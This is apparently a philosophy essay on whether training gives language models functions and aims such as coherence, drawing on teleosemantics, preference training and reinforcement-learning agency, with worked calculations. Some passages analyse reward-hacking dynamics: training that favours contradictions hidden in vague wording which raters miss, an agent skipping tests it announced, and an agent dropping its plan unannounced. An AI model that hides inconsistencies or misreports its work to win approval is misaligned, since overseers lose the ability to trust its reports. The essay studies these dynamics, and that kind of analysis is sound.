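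Looking for rivals inside the network is more promising. Garson's theory requires a population whose members affect each other's prospects through a shared resource. The error that remains in a prediction is a little like such a resource, because a component that lowers the loss leaves less error for the others to remove. If another component has already added 3 to the log-odds of "rose", then *p* is about 0.953 before *w* contributes anything. The gradient on *w* is then about −0.047 instead of −0.5, so *w* grows less than a tenth as fast.

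One mechanism can even displace another. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as the hours do on a clock. It first memorised particular sums, but later worked out the answers by a general method, in effect placing the numbers on a circle and adding them there. The comparison with animals competing at a waterhole is only partial, though, because a component that loses out to another may just stop growing rather than disappear.

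Butlin avoids the problem by comparing the learning system as a whole to a population. The system keeps or changes a feature, just as a trait spreads or dies out in a population. This comparison doesn't require rivals. Neither does Shea's account, which treats learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right. Requiring rivals would also have the awkward consequence that if a rat gradually strengthened a single habit because it brought food, and no other habit gave way to it, the habit would have no function.

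Reinforcement learning has variants to select among, because the model generates many responses. For example, only some of R1-Zero's attempts included reflection.

### Calculation in place of trial

A breeder lets some animals reproduce and not others, whereas gradient descent calculates a small change to each weight.

Goldstein and Levinstein regard this as the crucial difference from natural selection, in which mutations are random. They don't think it matters for teleosemantics, because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of what counts as pursuing it normally or abnormally. This reply seems too quick. A selected function has to help explain why the thing that has it exists, so it isn't enough that we may naturally speak of a goal wherever something is being optimised. They need to show that a component's effects can still explain its existence when training calculates changes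 instead of trying them out.

Suppose a cruder training program tries *w* at 0.05 and at −0.05, finds losses of about 0.668 and 0.718, and keeps 0.05. That is variation followed by selection. Gradient descent doesn't try −0.05, but both methods reach 0.05 because a larger *w* gives more probability to the word that came next. It would be odd if the component had a function when trained by the cruder method but not when trained by gradient descent.

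An engineer, however, can calculate that a thick beam will hold without watching a thin one collapse. The beam's function then comes from the engineer's plan, and perhaps a calculated weight is more like the beam than like the zebra's stripes. But the engineer knows what the beam is supposed to do, whereas the training program computes a number for each weight without any description of what the component does, and the developers usually don't have one either. Training is closer to learning from experience than to following a plan, because the calculation also depends on what happened when the network processed a piece of text. If the component had been inactive at that point, the gradient on *w* would have been zero.

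### Parts that are there for other reasons

If a component never becomes active on any training text and its weight starts at 0.3, the weight will still be 0.3 at the end of training, unless the training program shrinks idle weights, as some do. The weight has survived every update without doing anything, so survival alone is not evidence of a function.

Other features come from the architecture. In the usual design, a language model predicts each token using only the tokens before it, whatever its weights are. Training never varied this feature, so training can't have selected for it, although the designers may have had good reasons for choosing it.

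These cases limit what one can say about a network, but training may still give some of its parts a function. Animals have by-products too, such as the noise of the heart. Even networks that come from a real population contain parts that do nothing. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) studies "Markov brains", small networks bred by simulated evolution, and describes a knock-out test for finding their inert nodes. The test forces a node's input to 0 and then to 1, and the node is inert if neither change affects the network's fitness.

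A knock-out test shows only a part's role function. To find out why the part is there, researchers would need copies of the network saved during training, to see whether the part grew stronger because it lowered the loss.

By-products can also acquire functions. In the worked example, part of the component detects the earlier claim about costs, and training can adjust this detector too. The gradient that reaches it is (*p* − 1) × *w*, which is zero at the start and about −0.024 after the first update. Training can't improve the detector through this route until the network has begun to use it, so some rough version must already have existed, by chance or because it was useful for something else. The detector can still acquire a function later, just as a wing can be for flying even though the mutations that produced it were random.

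### After training stops

Developers usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it. After that, training no longer reinforces a component for catching contradictions or corrects it for missing them, so nothing is preserving the component for what it does.

Butlin prefers to judge whether a system is an agent by asking what caused its outputs. A frozen system can no longer learn, but its outputs still result from the learning that shaped it, so freezing makes no difference to whether it is an agent. The alternative is to say that only systems that can still learn are agents, in which case a system stops being one when its developers freeze it. Butlin's reasoning seems right for functions too. An animal's heart is much like a frozen component, because natural selection acted on the hearts of its ancestors and cannot now improve this one.

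Godfrey-Smith's theory counts only recent selection, but the end of a frozen model's training still counts, however long ago it was. It remains the model's most recent period of selection because the model, unlike the penguin's flipper, has no later history of selection in which an old function could lapse.

Suppose developers trained a model on short conversations and a law firm now uses it to compare witness statements. A mechanism that smooths over inconsistencies might have helped in the conversations but would do harm in the law firm's work. It would still have the function it acquired in training, just as the frog's snap is still for getting food when an experimenter supplies only pellets.

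The case for selected functions in networks is good on theories that accept learning as a source of functions. It is less straightforward on Millikan's theory, which requires copying. On her theory, a component of a single network would need a derived function, one it gets from the mechanism that produced it. That mechanism is a training program, which people wrote for their own purposes, so the explanation would involve human purposes.

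A critic can also accept that training is a form of selection, but deny that this explains much. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals without language, which evolved to do things like feed and flee, and that it loses its explanatory force when philosophers apply it to systems selected for linguistic adequacy. This seriously challenges the idea that a model's internal states are about costs or companies. It is less of a problem for the claim that a model has the function of keeping text consistent, because consistency is a relation between sentences, and a mechanism might produce it without any contact with what the sentences describe.

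### Functions that come from people

A tin opener is for opening tins because people make and use it for that. A language model's functions might come from people in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes software among the candidates for things made intentionally for a purpose, so a model doesn't have to be a solid object to qualify.

This view works better for the whole model than for its parts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) notes that people ordinarily build technical systems step by step, from components whose specific functions they understand well. Nobody builds the inside of a language model this way. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes training from its result. The training procedure is so transparent that students in a first course often write their own version,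 but the trained network is opaque, in that nobody can survey all the factors that govern its behaviour.

According to Iwan Williams's *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), Hurshman argues in *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* (2024) that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. That conclusion is hard to avoid if a part gets its function from somebody's intention that it do a particular thing. But it doesn't count against selected functions, such as the zebra's stripes deterring flies, because those don't depend on anyone's beliefs.

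At the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), Williams presented the view that intentions can give a component a function even when nobody knows what the component does. A whole system's deployment function is what people deploy it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict tokens. A component has a deployment function of its own if what it does helps the system perform its deployment function.

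Williams's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the structures made it survive. Williams concludes that forming them was a function of the minerals. By the same reasoning, catching contradictions is a function of a component that does so if users want reliable summaries and the component helps provide them.

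However, if Roman builders kept using a recipe because harbour walls made with it lasted, the minerals also have a history of selection. A better test would be a one-off batch used in the sea. Williams would still say that its minerals had the function, but a defender of selected functions probably wouldn't.

Williams sets three requirements for a theory of functions meant to explain what an AI system's states represent. The theory must allow for components to malfunction and to misrepresent. The functions must also be relevant to the explanations researchers give when they say a model represents something. Williams thinks deployment functions meet all three requirements, while selected functions meet only the first two.

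Williams holds that a component can malfunction because users expect something of the whole system. A component that fails to make its usual contribution is then doing its job badly, which Cummins's role functions don't allow for. But Williams defines a component as having a function if it *contributes* to what the system is for. A broken component contributes nothing, so strictly it has no function to fail at, and Wright's first condition has the same problem. Williams can appeal to what the component usually does, which covers one that normally catches contradictions and misses one today, but not one that has never worked. On Williams's account, a component that fails to carry the information it is supposed to carry also misrepresents, so the second requirement depends on the first.

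The third requirement is Williams's main argument against selected functions. Researchers who study the inside of a model usually want to predict its failures, fix its faults or make it more useful. They care what a component contributes to the task people now use the model for, which may differ from what it contributed in training. This is a fair description of much of that research, but whether a model has an aim at coherence is a different question. If a mechanism exists because it made text consistent, that is a fact about how the model was formed, and the model's current use doesn't change it.

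### Whether the users' purpose could be the model's own

A deployment function somewhat resembles an aim, because it belongs to the whole system and gives a standard by which the system's outputs succeed or fail. But it can change while the system stays the same. Suppose one company uses a model to write consistent reports, and another uses a copy with the same weights to write dialogue for a forgetful character who keeps contradicting earlier lines. The two copies have opposite deployment functions. If those functions were the models' own aims, a customer could give a model a new aim just by planning to use it differently.

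Still, an aim can originate in someone else's purpose. Shepherds wanted dogs that would round up sheep, so they bred from the dogs that did it best. This produced dogs with a drive to herd, and the drive belongs to the dog even though the shepherds' wishes help explain why it exists. A collie whose owners only want company may still try to round up their children.

Developers who want consistent answers can reward consistency in post-training. If a mechanism for consistency develops as a result, its selected function will match what the developers wanted, and it will keep that function when someone uses the model for something else. A user's instruction to be consistent might also lead a model to adopt the user's goal, but that depends on what the instruction changes inside the model, not only on what the user wants.

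The comparison with the collie is limited, because the dog has a drive as well as a history of selection. Even if training gave an AI the function of being consistent, that function alone would not be a drive. AlexNet, for example, has the function of classifying images, but Butlin holds that it pursues no goal, just as a heart pursues none.

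## Whether training selects for coherence or for likely text

A mechanism that makes a model's text more consistent usually makes it more probable too, because people mostly try not to contradict themselves. Coherence is the mechanism's function if training kept it because it made the text consistent. If training kept it because it made the text probable, coherence is a side effect, like the greenness of the balls in Sober's toy. A passage that people usually continue with a contradiction separates consistency from probability, just as repainting a ball separates color from size in the toy.

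### When the likely continuation is a contradiction

People write such passages fairly often. Witnesses change their stories under questioning, and novelists invent liars who lose track of their lies. Suppose a careless company report has claimed that costs rose in every quarter and now turns to the spring. In 60% of the training passages that begin this way, the writer goes on to say that costs fell, which contradicts the earlier claim. In the other 40%, the writer says that they rose. If a model gives the consistent word "rose" a probability of *p*, and gives "fell" the rest, then

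average loss = −0.4 log *p* − 0.6 log(1 − *p*)

The average loss is lowest when *p*, the probability the model gives "rose", is 0.4, so the best predictor matches the 60/40 split, with an average loss of 0.673 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that gave "rose" a probability of 0.99 would write much more consistent reports, but its average loss would be 2.77 nats, about four times as high. Further pre-training on these passages would push *p* back down to 0.4, removing the extra consistency.

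Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Shea in using training history to decide what counts as success for a model, although Williams's later talk favoured deployment functions. Pre-training updates depend only on how well the model's predictions match the actual next token, so they would not correct a false or inconsistent continuation if it were the most probable one. Williams concludes that a model with only pre-training has the function of predicting the most probable next token.

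One could object that consistency and likelihood are more closely connected than colour and size. Green paint doesn't make a ball small, but a continuation is often likely *because* it is consistent, since writers choose words that fit what they have already written. Evolution selected hearts both for pumping and for circulating blood, because pumping circulates blood. Pre-training may likewise select for consistency because consistency makes text more likely.

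Training favours coherence when the text comes from careful writers, but the same kind of update favours contradiction when the writers are careless. In both cases, the model scores better by being as consistent as the writer was, which is the function one would expect a mimic to have.

Parts of the network may still have functions. To predict both careless and careful reports well, a network has to identify which word agrees with the earlier claim and estimate how careful the writer is. A component that checks for agreement could have the function of detecting contradictions, because detecting them helped the network predict both kinds of report. But other components would use its signal to reproduce contradictions as well as to avoid them. Pre-training can therefore give a network a mechanism for detecting contradictions without giving the model the function of avoiding them.

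Williams describes a similar possibility for geography. A model continuing text by someone who knows little geography might start from a country's true capital and then adjust its answer away from it. Or it might rely only on which names tend to occur together. These methods could give different results for Australia, whose name probably appears more often with Sydney than with Canberra. The training objective is the same either way, so only experiments on a network's internal states could show which method it uses.

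### What preference training changes

A model asked for the capital of Poland answers "Warsaw". Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people go on writing "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model, and it still answers "Warsaw". It now fails if its task is to answer factual questions, but still succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

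Nothing inside the model has changed, so we can't tell from its present state which task it has. Williams looks at its training instead. A model that has had only pre-training succeeds with "Warsaw" because that is still how people finish the sentence. Preference training is different because raters judge what an answer means. Developers may ask them, for example, how helpful, honest and harmless it is. Falsehood or incoherence then tends to make an answer lose. Williams thinks a model with this history can have the task of giving true answers, in which case "Warsaw" has become a mistake.

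The careless report shows how this can change a model's behaviour. Suppose developers give a reward of 1 when the model continues consistently and 0 when it contradicts itself. In preference training they usually also subtract a penalty that grows as the new model moves away from the base model. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the base model gives to a continuation *x*, *q*(*x*) the new model's probability, *r*(*x*) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

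Σ *q*(*x*) *r*(*x*) − β Σ *q*(*x*) log[*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the new model has moved from the base model. The whole expression is highest when *q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*)/β). With β at 0.5, the calculation is

consistent: 0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96

contradictory: 0.6 × e⁰ = 0.60

probability of consistency = 2.96 / (2.96 + 0.60) ≈ 0.83

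The model now continues consistently 83% of the time instead of 40%. The penalty keeps it below 100%. A model that was always consistent would score about 0.54 on the full expression, compared with 0.63 for the 83% model and 0.40 for the unchanged base model. If the developers weakened the penalty to 0.1, the best model would be consistent more than 99.99% of the time.

In this example, training selects for consistency. Likelihood cannot explain the result, because the contradiction was the likelier continuation and still became less common. The remaining 17% of contradictions persist because the penalty preserves what the model learned from human writers. A real model's coherence is probably also partly copied and partly rewarded.

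### Whether text can connect a model to the world

Williams's verdict on "Warsaw" assumes that training on text and ratings can make a model answerable to Poland itself, not only to what people write about Poland. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) defend this kind of connection in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The title adapts Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" of 1990. Harnad imagined a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each definition leads the learner to more words, never to the things those words stand for. A language model computes with vectors (lists of numbers), but it seems to be in much the same position.

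Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry with an imaginary octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the messages well enough to take over one side of the conversation. It can then reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no way of connecting the word to an actual coconut.

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions from teleosemantics. An internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and if a selection process gave it the function of carrying that information. They think language models can easily meet the first condition, because people who deal with the world wrote the training text. Most people know of enriched uranium only through what others have said or written, but their thoughts are still about uranium. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that appeals to history may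 make reference too thin, by requiring only that a model's word trace back to some person's use of it and then to an object. This objection is reasonable if only the first condition is met, so the argument depends heavily on the second.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions to show that a model can meet the second condition. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and an ultimate function is something broader that the model achieves by doing so, such as describing the world accurately.

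Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns preference training. If raters mark down factual errors, training tends to preserve internal states that help the model give true answers, and which answers are true depends on the world. They also argue that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. For instance, a model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the position on the board, because the position determines which moves are legal. In a 2026 post about the paper, they call this second argument more tentative and say it is most plausible in formally constrained domains such as games.

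The word "ultimate" is an awkward fit for the board game. The model tracks the board as a means of predicting moves, and the updates depend only on the prediction. With preference training, the model predicts tokens to produce an answer, and the updates depend on how good the answer is. This difference affects what counts as success for the model as a whole. That tracking the board is only a means doesn't count against the claim that the game-playing model represents it. Edge-detecting cells in an animal's visual system are also just a means of finding food, and they still represent edges.

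Preference training also reverses the role of coherence. In pre-training, working out what would be consistent is a means of producing likely text. Preference training makes likely text a means of giving a good answer, and consistency can be part of what makes the answer good.

Board games also hide the difference between correct and likely continuations, because every move in a record of legal games is legal. Ordinary prose contains many contradictions. The argument from games might apply to published proofs or working code, where contradictions are rarer, but not to company reports.

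Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can give a model a temporary function. A user might list some colour names with their numerical codes, then ask for the code of an unlisted colour. Whether the answer succeeds depends on the colour. This is a reasonable way to describe the task, but the prompt leaves the weights unchanged and nothing has been preserved because of past success, so the temporary function looks more like a deployment function.

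Jumbly Grindrod doubts the argument from preference training. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) calls it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should decide whether a model's words are about anything, given that fine-tuning isn't what makes models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that many simple animals have states that are about the world, while a complex system could produce impressive output without having such states. Their reply seems right, and it applies to coherence too. Pre-training may supply nearly all of a model's ability to write consistently, while preference training makes contradiction a failure. Grindrod's description of fine-tuning as marginal is also dated, given how much reinforcement learning some developers now do.

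A more serious objection concerns what the ratings measure. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) concludes that the internal features of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them toward the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of a model's output. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that a model trained on text learns that people *say* Paris is the capital of France.

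On this view, "Warsaw" would still be a success after preference training. Few people in Williams's story have heard about the move to Kraków, so a rater would probably approve the old answer. Williams could reply that "Warsaw" was true when raters approved it during training, and that they believed it partly because it was true. But because the facts and the raters' beliefs agreed during training, the training history fits both selection for true answers and selection for answers raters believe, much as the frog's history fits both catching food and catching small dark moving things.

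Cojocariu asks what training selects against. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, so the animal that represents flies also suffers from its mistakes about them. In preference training, the rater has experience of the world, while the model receives a number. Cojocariu concludes that the model's history has a second-hand connection to the world, through the raters.

Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. For the settlers, "outside" soon means a lethal vacuum, and their language changes along with their lives. The model keeps suggesting a step outside for fresh air until someone retrains it on the settlers' writing. The case shows that the model depends entirely on people to keep it up to date. It is weaker evidence that the model's words aren't about the world, because the advice is a mistake only if the model's "outside" refers to what is beyond the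 door. A person who learned about the world from old books could make the same mistake.

Much of this dispute does not apply to coherence, because a rater can find a contradiction without looking beyond the text. But raters can mistake an inconsistent answer for a consistent one, just as they can mistake a false claim for a true one.

### What raters notice

A rater who reads the accounts summary quickly might miss its contradiction. If raters miss half of all contradictions at random, a contradictory continuation of the careless report gets an average reward of 0.5 instead of 0. With the same penalty as before, the best model is then consistent about 64% of the time, down from 83%. Training still selects for consistency, but less strongly. Selection doesn't have to be perfect to give a trait a function. Frogs' eyesight has a function even though many frogs with poor eyesight must have survived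 long enough to breed.

The problem is worse if raters miss the same kind of contradiction every time. Suppose the base model continues the report consistently 40% of the time, contradicts it openly 40% of the time, and contradicts it in vague wording the other 20%, such as "the spring brought welcome relief on the cost side". Raters catch every open contradiction and none of the vague ones. With the penalty still at 0.5, the best model changes as follows.

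| Continuation | Base model | Reward | Base probability × e^(reward/0.5) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 40% | 1 | 2.96 | 61% |
| Openly contradictory | 40% | 0 | 0.40 | 8% |
| Contradictory in vague wording | 20% | 1 | 1.48 | 31% |

The model has become more consistent, with contradictions falling from 60% to 39%, but hidden contradictions have risen from 20% to 31%. Consistent continuations were twice as common as hidden contradictions both before and after training, because the reward never distinguished between them. Training here selected for looking consistent, which increased real consistency because continuations that are consistent also look consistent.

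Several philosophers have reached similar conclusions about preference training in general. Cojocariu holds that this training selects for text that satisfies the evaluators. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) notes that a model has access to truths only through the people who supply its training data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort them. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that a model represents a class of appropriate writing, which its makers construct. If so, the makers' idea of what is appropriate limits how much real consistency training can favour.

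The raters' judgements also usually reach the language model through a reward model. If raters tended to prefer answers that repeat key phrases from earlier paragraphs, the reward model might learn to reward repetition. A mechanism in the language model could then acquire the function of repeating phrases, which would often make text more consistent but sometimes wouldn't. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the broader possibility that a model tracks features that matter for prediction or reward but do not correspond to any human concept. The choice between coherence and likely text may therefore be too narrow, because training might have selected for a property that nobody has named.

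Automatic checks avoid some of these problems. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one won't approve a wrong answer because it reads smoothly. But it usually doesn't score the text before the answer, so a contradiction there, as in R1-Zero's reasoning, lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong answer. A program that compared every figure in a summary with every other figure would select for real consistency among the figures, but not among the summary's other claims.

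### Coherent text and making sense to oneself

If raters never missed a contradiction, training could select for textual coherence, but Velleman's aim is self-intelligibility. For example, a coding agent might write "I will run the tests first", change the code without running them, and then accurately report that it planned to run the tests and didn't. A careful rater would find no contradiction in the report, but skipping the tests made no sense given what the agent had just said it would do. People sometimes do the opposite, acting sensibly but giving a muddled explanation afterwards.

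Reinforcement learning on long tasks might select for something closer to self-intelligibility. An agent that follows its own plans probably finishes more tasks than one that strays from them, so the habit of following plans could acquire a selected function. To find out whether training selected for the fit between plan and action, one would again look for cases where that fit doesn't help the agent finish the task. If an agent can finish faster by dropping its plan without saying so, a reward for finishing quickly favours dropping it. Following the plan is then a means of finishing the task, much as tracking consistency was a means of predicting text.

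It may also be unclear whose plan the agent is following. An agent may combine a language model with external memory, tools and a separate planning module, so Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system has representations at all. If one model writes the plan and another carries it out, the second model's actions fit the plan, but they can make sense to that model only if it has some view of itself that they fit.

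Some developers publish specifications of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. If developers score a model's responses by how well they match such a document, training can select for behaviour that fits the developers' description of the model, which may differ from the model's own. Matching the document is therefore not the same as self-intelligibility, even when the document describes a character as well as rules. Suppose one model describes itself as cautious and always runs the tests, while another describes itself as hasty and always skips them. Both act as they describe themselves, but if the specification calls for caution, only the first would get a good score.

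A reward for self-intelligibility would have to compare what a model does with the model's own view of itself, whatever that view is. Ratings for honesty come close, because a rater who can check the model's work may mark it down for saying it ran tests when it didn't. But a model can improve that score by changing its description to fit its behaviour. In Velleman's theory, an agent's expectations must also guide its behaviour, and the usual rewards for helpfulness, honesty and correct answers don't require this.

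Training on a specification might still produce an aim at coherence indirectly. If a model learned the specification so thoroughly that it became the model's view of itself, the model would behave the same way whether it was following the specification or doing what made sense to itself. The training record couldn't show which of these the reward had favoured. To tell them apart, researchers would need a model whose view of itself had come to differ from the specification, so they could see which of the two its behaviour followed.

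## What turns a function into an aim

Butlin compares agents with hearts and glaciers. A heart can pump well or badly, whereas there is no correct way for a glacier to grind down a valley. Like hearts, agents do things that can succeed or fail. But a heart isn't trying to pump and is not an agent, so agency requires more than a standard of success. If training gives a language model the function of writing coherently, we still need to know what would make coherence an aim of the model.

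Learning may be what turns a function into an aim. An animal can find out for itself what works, whereas a heart's function is inherited.

### Dretske's bird

Fred Dretske defined action as behaviour governed by thought, and explained both in terms of learning. On his account, as Butlin states it, an output of type B is an action when it comes from an arrangement that meets three conditions:

1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment.
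2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at a pellet, and it tastes good. After a few such meals, the visual state begins to cause pecking. If the state had occurred when red pebbles were in view instead, pecking would have brought no food, and the state would not have come to cause it. According to Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, or amounts to the bird's "thinking" that they are there, and eating them is an action.

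The third condition is meant to ensure that the content of the thought matters. Dretske observed that a soprano's song can shatter a glass, but the glass would shatter whatever the words meant. By contrast, the bird pecks because its state correlates with pellets, and that correlation also gives the state its content.

Butlin objects that AlexNet, the image classifier, meets all three conditions. Training linked its "panda" activations to the answer "panda" because they correlate with pictures of pandas, just as the bird's visual state correlates with pellets. By Dretske's conditions, labelling a panda is an action and AlexNet is an agent. Butlin thinks this is wrong because AlexNet pursues no goal.

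Dretske would also have objected to the result. In 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial does. Butlin finds this surprising because Dretske had already discussed artificial networks that learn.

Accepting AlexNet as a very modest kind of agent would make spam filters agents too, and the word would no longer mark much of a difference. Butlin's objection is more convincing if Dretske's conditions leave out some real difference between AlexNet and the bird.

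### Credit for what comes later

When the bird hops toward a pellet, it changes what it sees next. AlexNet's answers never changed which picture came next, so no answer could help it give a better one later.

Reinforcement learning deals with situations like the bird's. The system receives a description of the current state, produces an action, and then receives a numerical reward and a new state that depends partly on the action. Butlin's main example is DQN, a 2015 network that learned to play Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score. Nobody told it which joystick movement was correct, and a move that left the score unchanged could still be essential to a high score later.

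Butlin therefore proposes an "instrumental view" of agency. An entity is an agent if and only if

1. it responds to different inputs with different outputs, at least partly because of what it has learned, and
2. the process that produces these responses is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that information about how outputs change later inputs influences the process, and that its function is to bring about more of a certain kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

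An episode is a complete run of interaction, such as one game. The two conditions have to work together. A robot programmed to go efficiently through one particular maze makes each turn for the sake of the next, but it hasn't learned to do so. AlexNet has learned, but it doesn't produce any output for the sake of a later one.

DQN's learning rule shows how an early action can get credit for a later success. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action it updates the estimate:

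new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

R is the reward it has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state. The discount γ makes later rewards count less, and α is the step size. The part in square brackets is called the temporal-difference error.

Take a game with two moves. The player picks up a key, which scores nothing, and then opens a door, which scores 10 and ends the game. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and start both estimates at 0. In the first game,

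key: 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0

door: 0 + 0.5 × (10 + 0 − 0) = 5

In the second game, the key leads to a state that the system now values at 5, so

key: 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25

door: 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5

| After | Value of taking the key | Value of opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Game 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| Game 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many games | 9 | 10 |

Suppose a coin also lies next to the key, and taking the coin scores 4 points but ends the game, so the coin's value can never rise above 4. After three games with the key, the system rates the key above the coin, even though picking up the key has never scored a point.

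To teach the same game by supervised learning, someone would have to label each screen with the correct move. The system would learn "take the key" as the answer to one screen and "open the door" as the answer to another, and no credit would pass back from the door to the key. If a screen were wrongly labelled "take the coin", nothing that happened at the door could correct the label. With the right labels, the system would play as well as DQN, but Butlin holds that such a mimic is not an agent.

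### From the parts to the whole

Training preserves weights in both AlexNet and DQN because of what those weights do, so parts of both networks can have functions. For DQN, we can also give a different kind of explanation, that the system takes the key because doing so leads to more reward over the game.

For Butlin, this second kind of explanation attributes a goal, and the goal belongs to the whole system. Only the whole system plays the game. A single component may detect keys or compare two values, but it does not pick up the key, see the door and open it. The standard also applies to the whole system, so a half-trained system that takes the coin has made a poor move even if we find no malfunctioning part.

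Butlin intends all agents, and only agents, to have goals in this sense. Such goals are less than what we usually mean when we say that someone has a goal in mind, and whether an aim must be represented is a further question. Butlin does not test the account on living things. It would count in the account's favour if it classed most animals as agents, but not most plants, populations or organs.

The account is clearer about whether a system has a goal than about what the goal is. Butlin describes the goal as greater reward over an episode. But in the key game, getting reward, scoring points and opening doors always go together, so the history fits all three, just as the frog's history fits both food and small dark things. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question the hypothesis that every goal can be thought of as maximising a reward signal, which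 they call a dogma. If developers reward a language model for consistent answers, we might therefore describe its aim as consistency, approval or reward, and Butlin's conditions alone don't determine which description is right.

### Why a base model falls short

In 2022 Butlin concluded that base models are not agents. In pre-training, the next token comes from an existing text, whatever the model predicted, so the model can't learn to choose one word because it makes a later word easier to get right. When people use the trained model to write long passages, each word it produces does become part of its input. An ability to choose words that make later ones easier to get right would then be useful, but nothing in training taught it. The forum post *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* similarly argues that a predictor has no apparent incentive to develop instrumental abilities that reach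 beyond a single prediction.

In the networks that most language models use, credit does pass back during pre-training, but only to the model's internal processing and never to its choice of words. Calculations at later words in a training passage can draw on numbers computed at earlier ones, so the error at a later word also adjusts the earlier calculations. A model reading "costs rose in every quarter" can learn to store that claim in a form that will help it predict words three paragraphs later. Butlin's second condition is about outputs that change later inputs, so this looks more like learning what to remember than learning how to act.

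Looking ahead isn't enough for agency either. Some translation systems use beam search, which generates several possible sentences and compares their probabilities before selecting one. Butlin argues that this isn't agency because the output is the whole sentence, and the system doesn't choose it for its effect on what comes next. A base model might learn to do something similar internally, computing how a sentence could end before choosing its next word. That still wouldn't be agency if its only purpose was to predict that word.

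*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a university lecture that compares recent papers on the subject, reports that in 2024 Butlin took a softer view than before and treated chatbots without fine-tuning as borderline. These chatbots can learn "in context", meaning they get better at a task from examples or results in their input, with no change to their weights. A base model that switches to a better method after an error message appears in its input has changed its behaviour in response to a result. On this view, whether it is an agent depends on whether it does this systematically.

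The self-correction in the accounts summary is somewhat like this, because the contradictory claim is in the model's input when it writes the correction. But a single correction is weak evidence of systematic learning, and a base model could have learned the pattern from writers who corrected themselves.

### One reply or many tokens

Post-training adds rewards, but rewards alone don't make a system an agent in Butlin's sense. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a system has to learn which of several levers with random payouts pays best on average. Butlin says that systems that solve such problems are not generally agents. Pulling a lever brings a reward but leaves the situation as it was, so the system never has to exploit the effects of its own choices.

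Preference training can look just like this. The model receives a prompt, writes a reply, gets a score, and then receives an unrelated prompt. If the whole reply counts as one action, the model is choosing among an enormous number of levers. In that case, it may learn to choose coherent replies because they score higher, but it doesn't do one thing for the sake of another.

If each token counts as an action, the model's outputs do affect its later inputs, because every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. The episode is then the whole reply. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, calls reinforcement learning the basis for agency in artificial systems, and gives a puzzle that shows how early tokens can matter. Julia has two sisters and one brother, Martin. How many sisters does Martin have? A model that answers immediately may say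 two, but a model that first writes that there are three girls in total is more likely to give the correct answer, three.

Suppose a model attempts the puzzle eight times and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Four attempts begin by counting the girls, and three of these are right. The other four answer at once, and only one is right. The average reward is 0.5. A common training method compares each attempt with this average, then makes every token in an above-average attempt more likely and every token in a below-average attempt less likely. For the attempts that count the girls, the average adjustment is

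(3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5) / 4 = +0.25

It is −0.25 for the attempts that answer at once. The model becomes more likely to begin by counting, although counting brought no reward until the answer came. The method resembles Monte Carlo control, which Butlin accepts as sufficient for agency. Monte Carlo control estimates an action's value by averaging the total rewards that followed it in past episodes, without predicting which state the action will lead to.

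The training method doesn't determine whether replies or tokens count as actions. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update is the same on either description. Counting tokens as actions may seem like a trick, because we could turn any bandit problem into a sequence by having the system type the number of its chosen lever one digit at a time, and that surely wouldn't make the system an agent.

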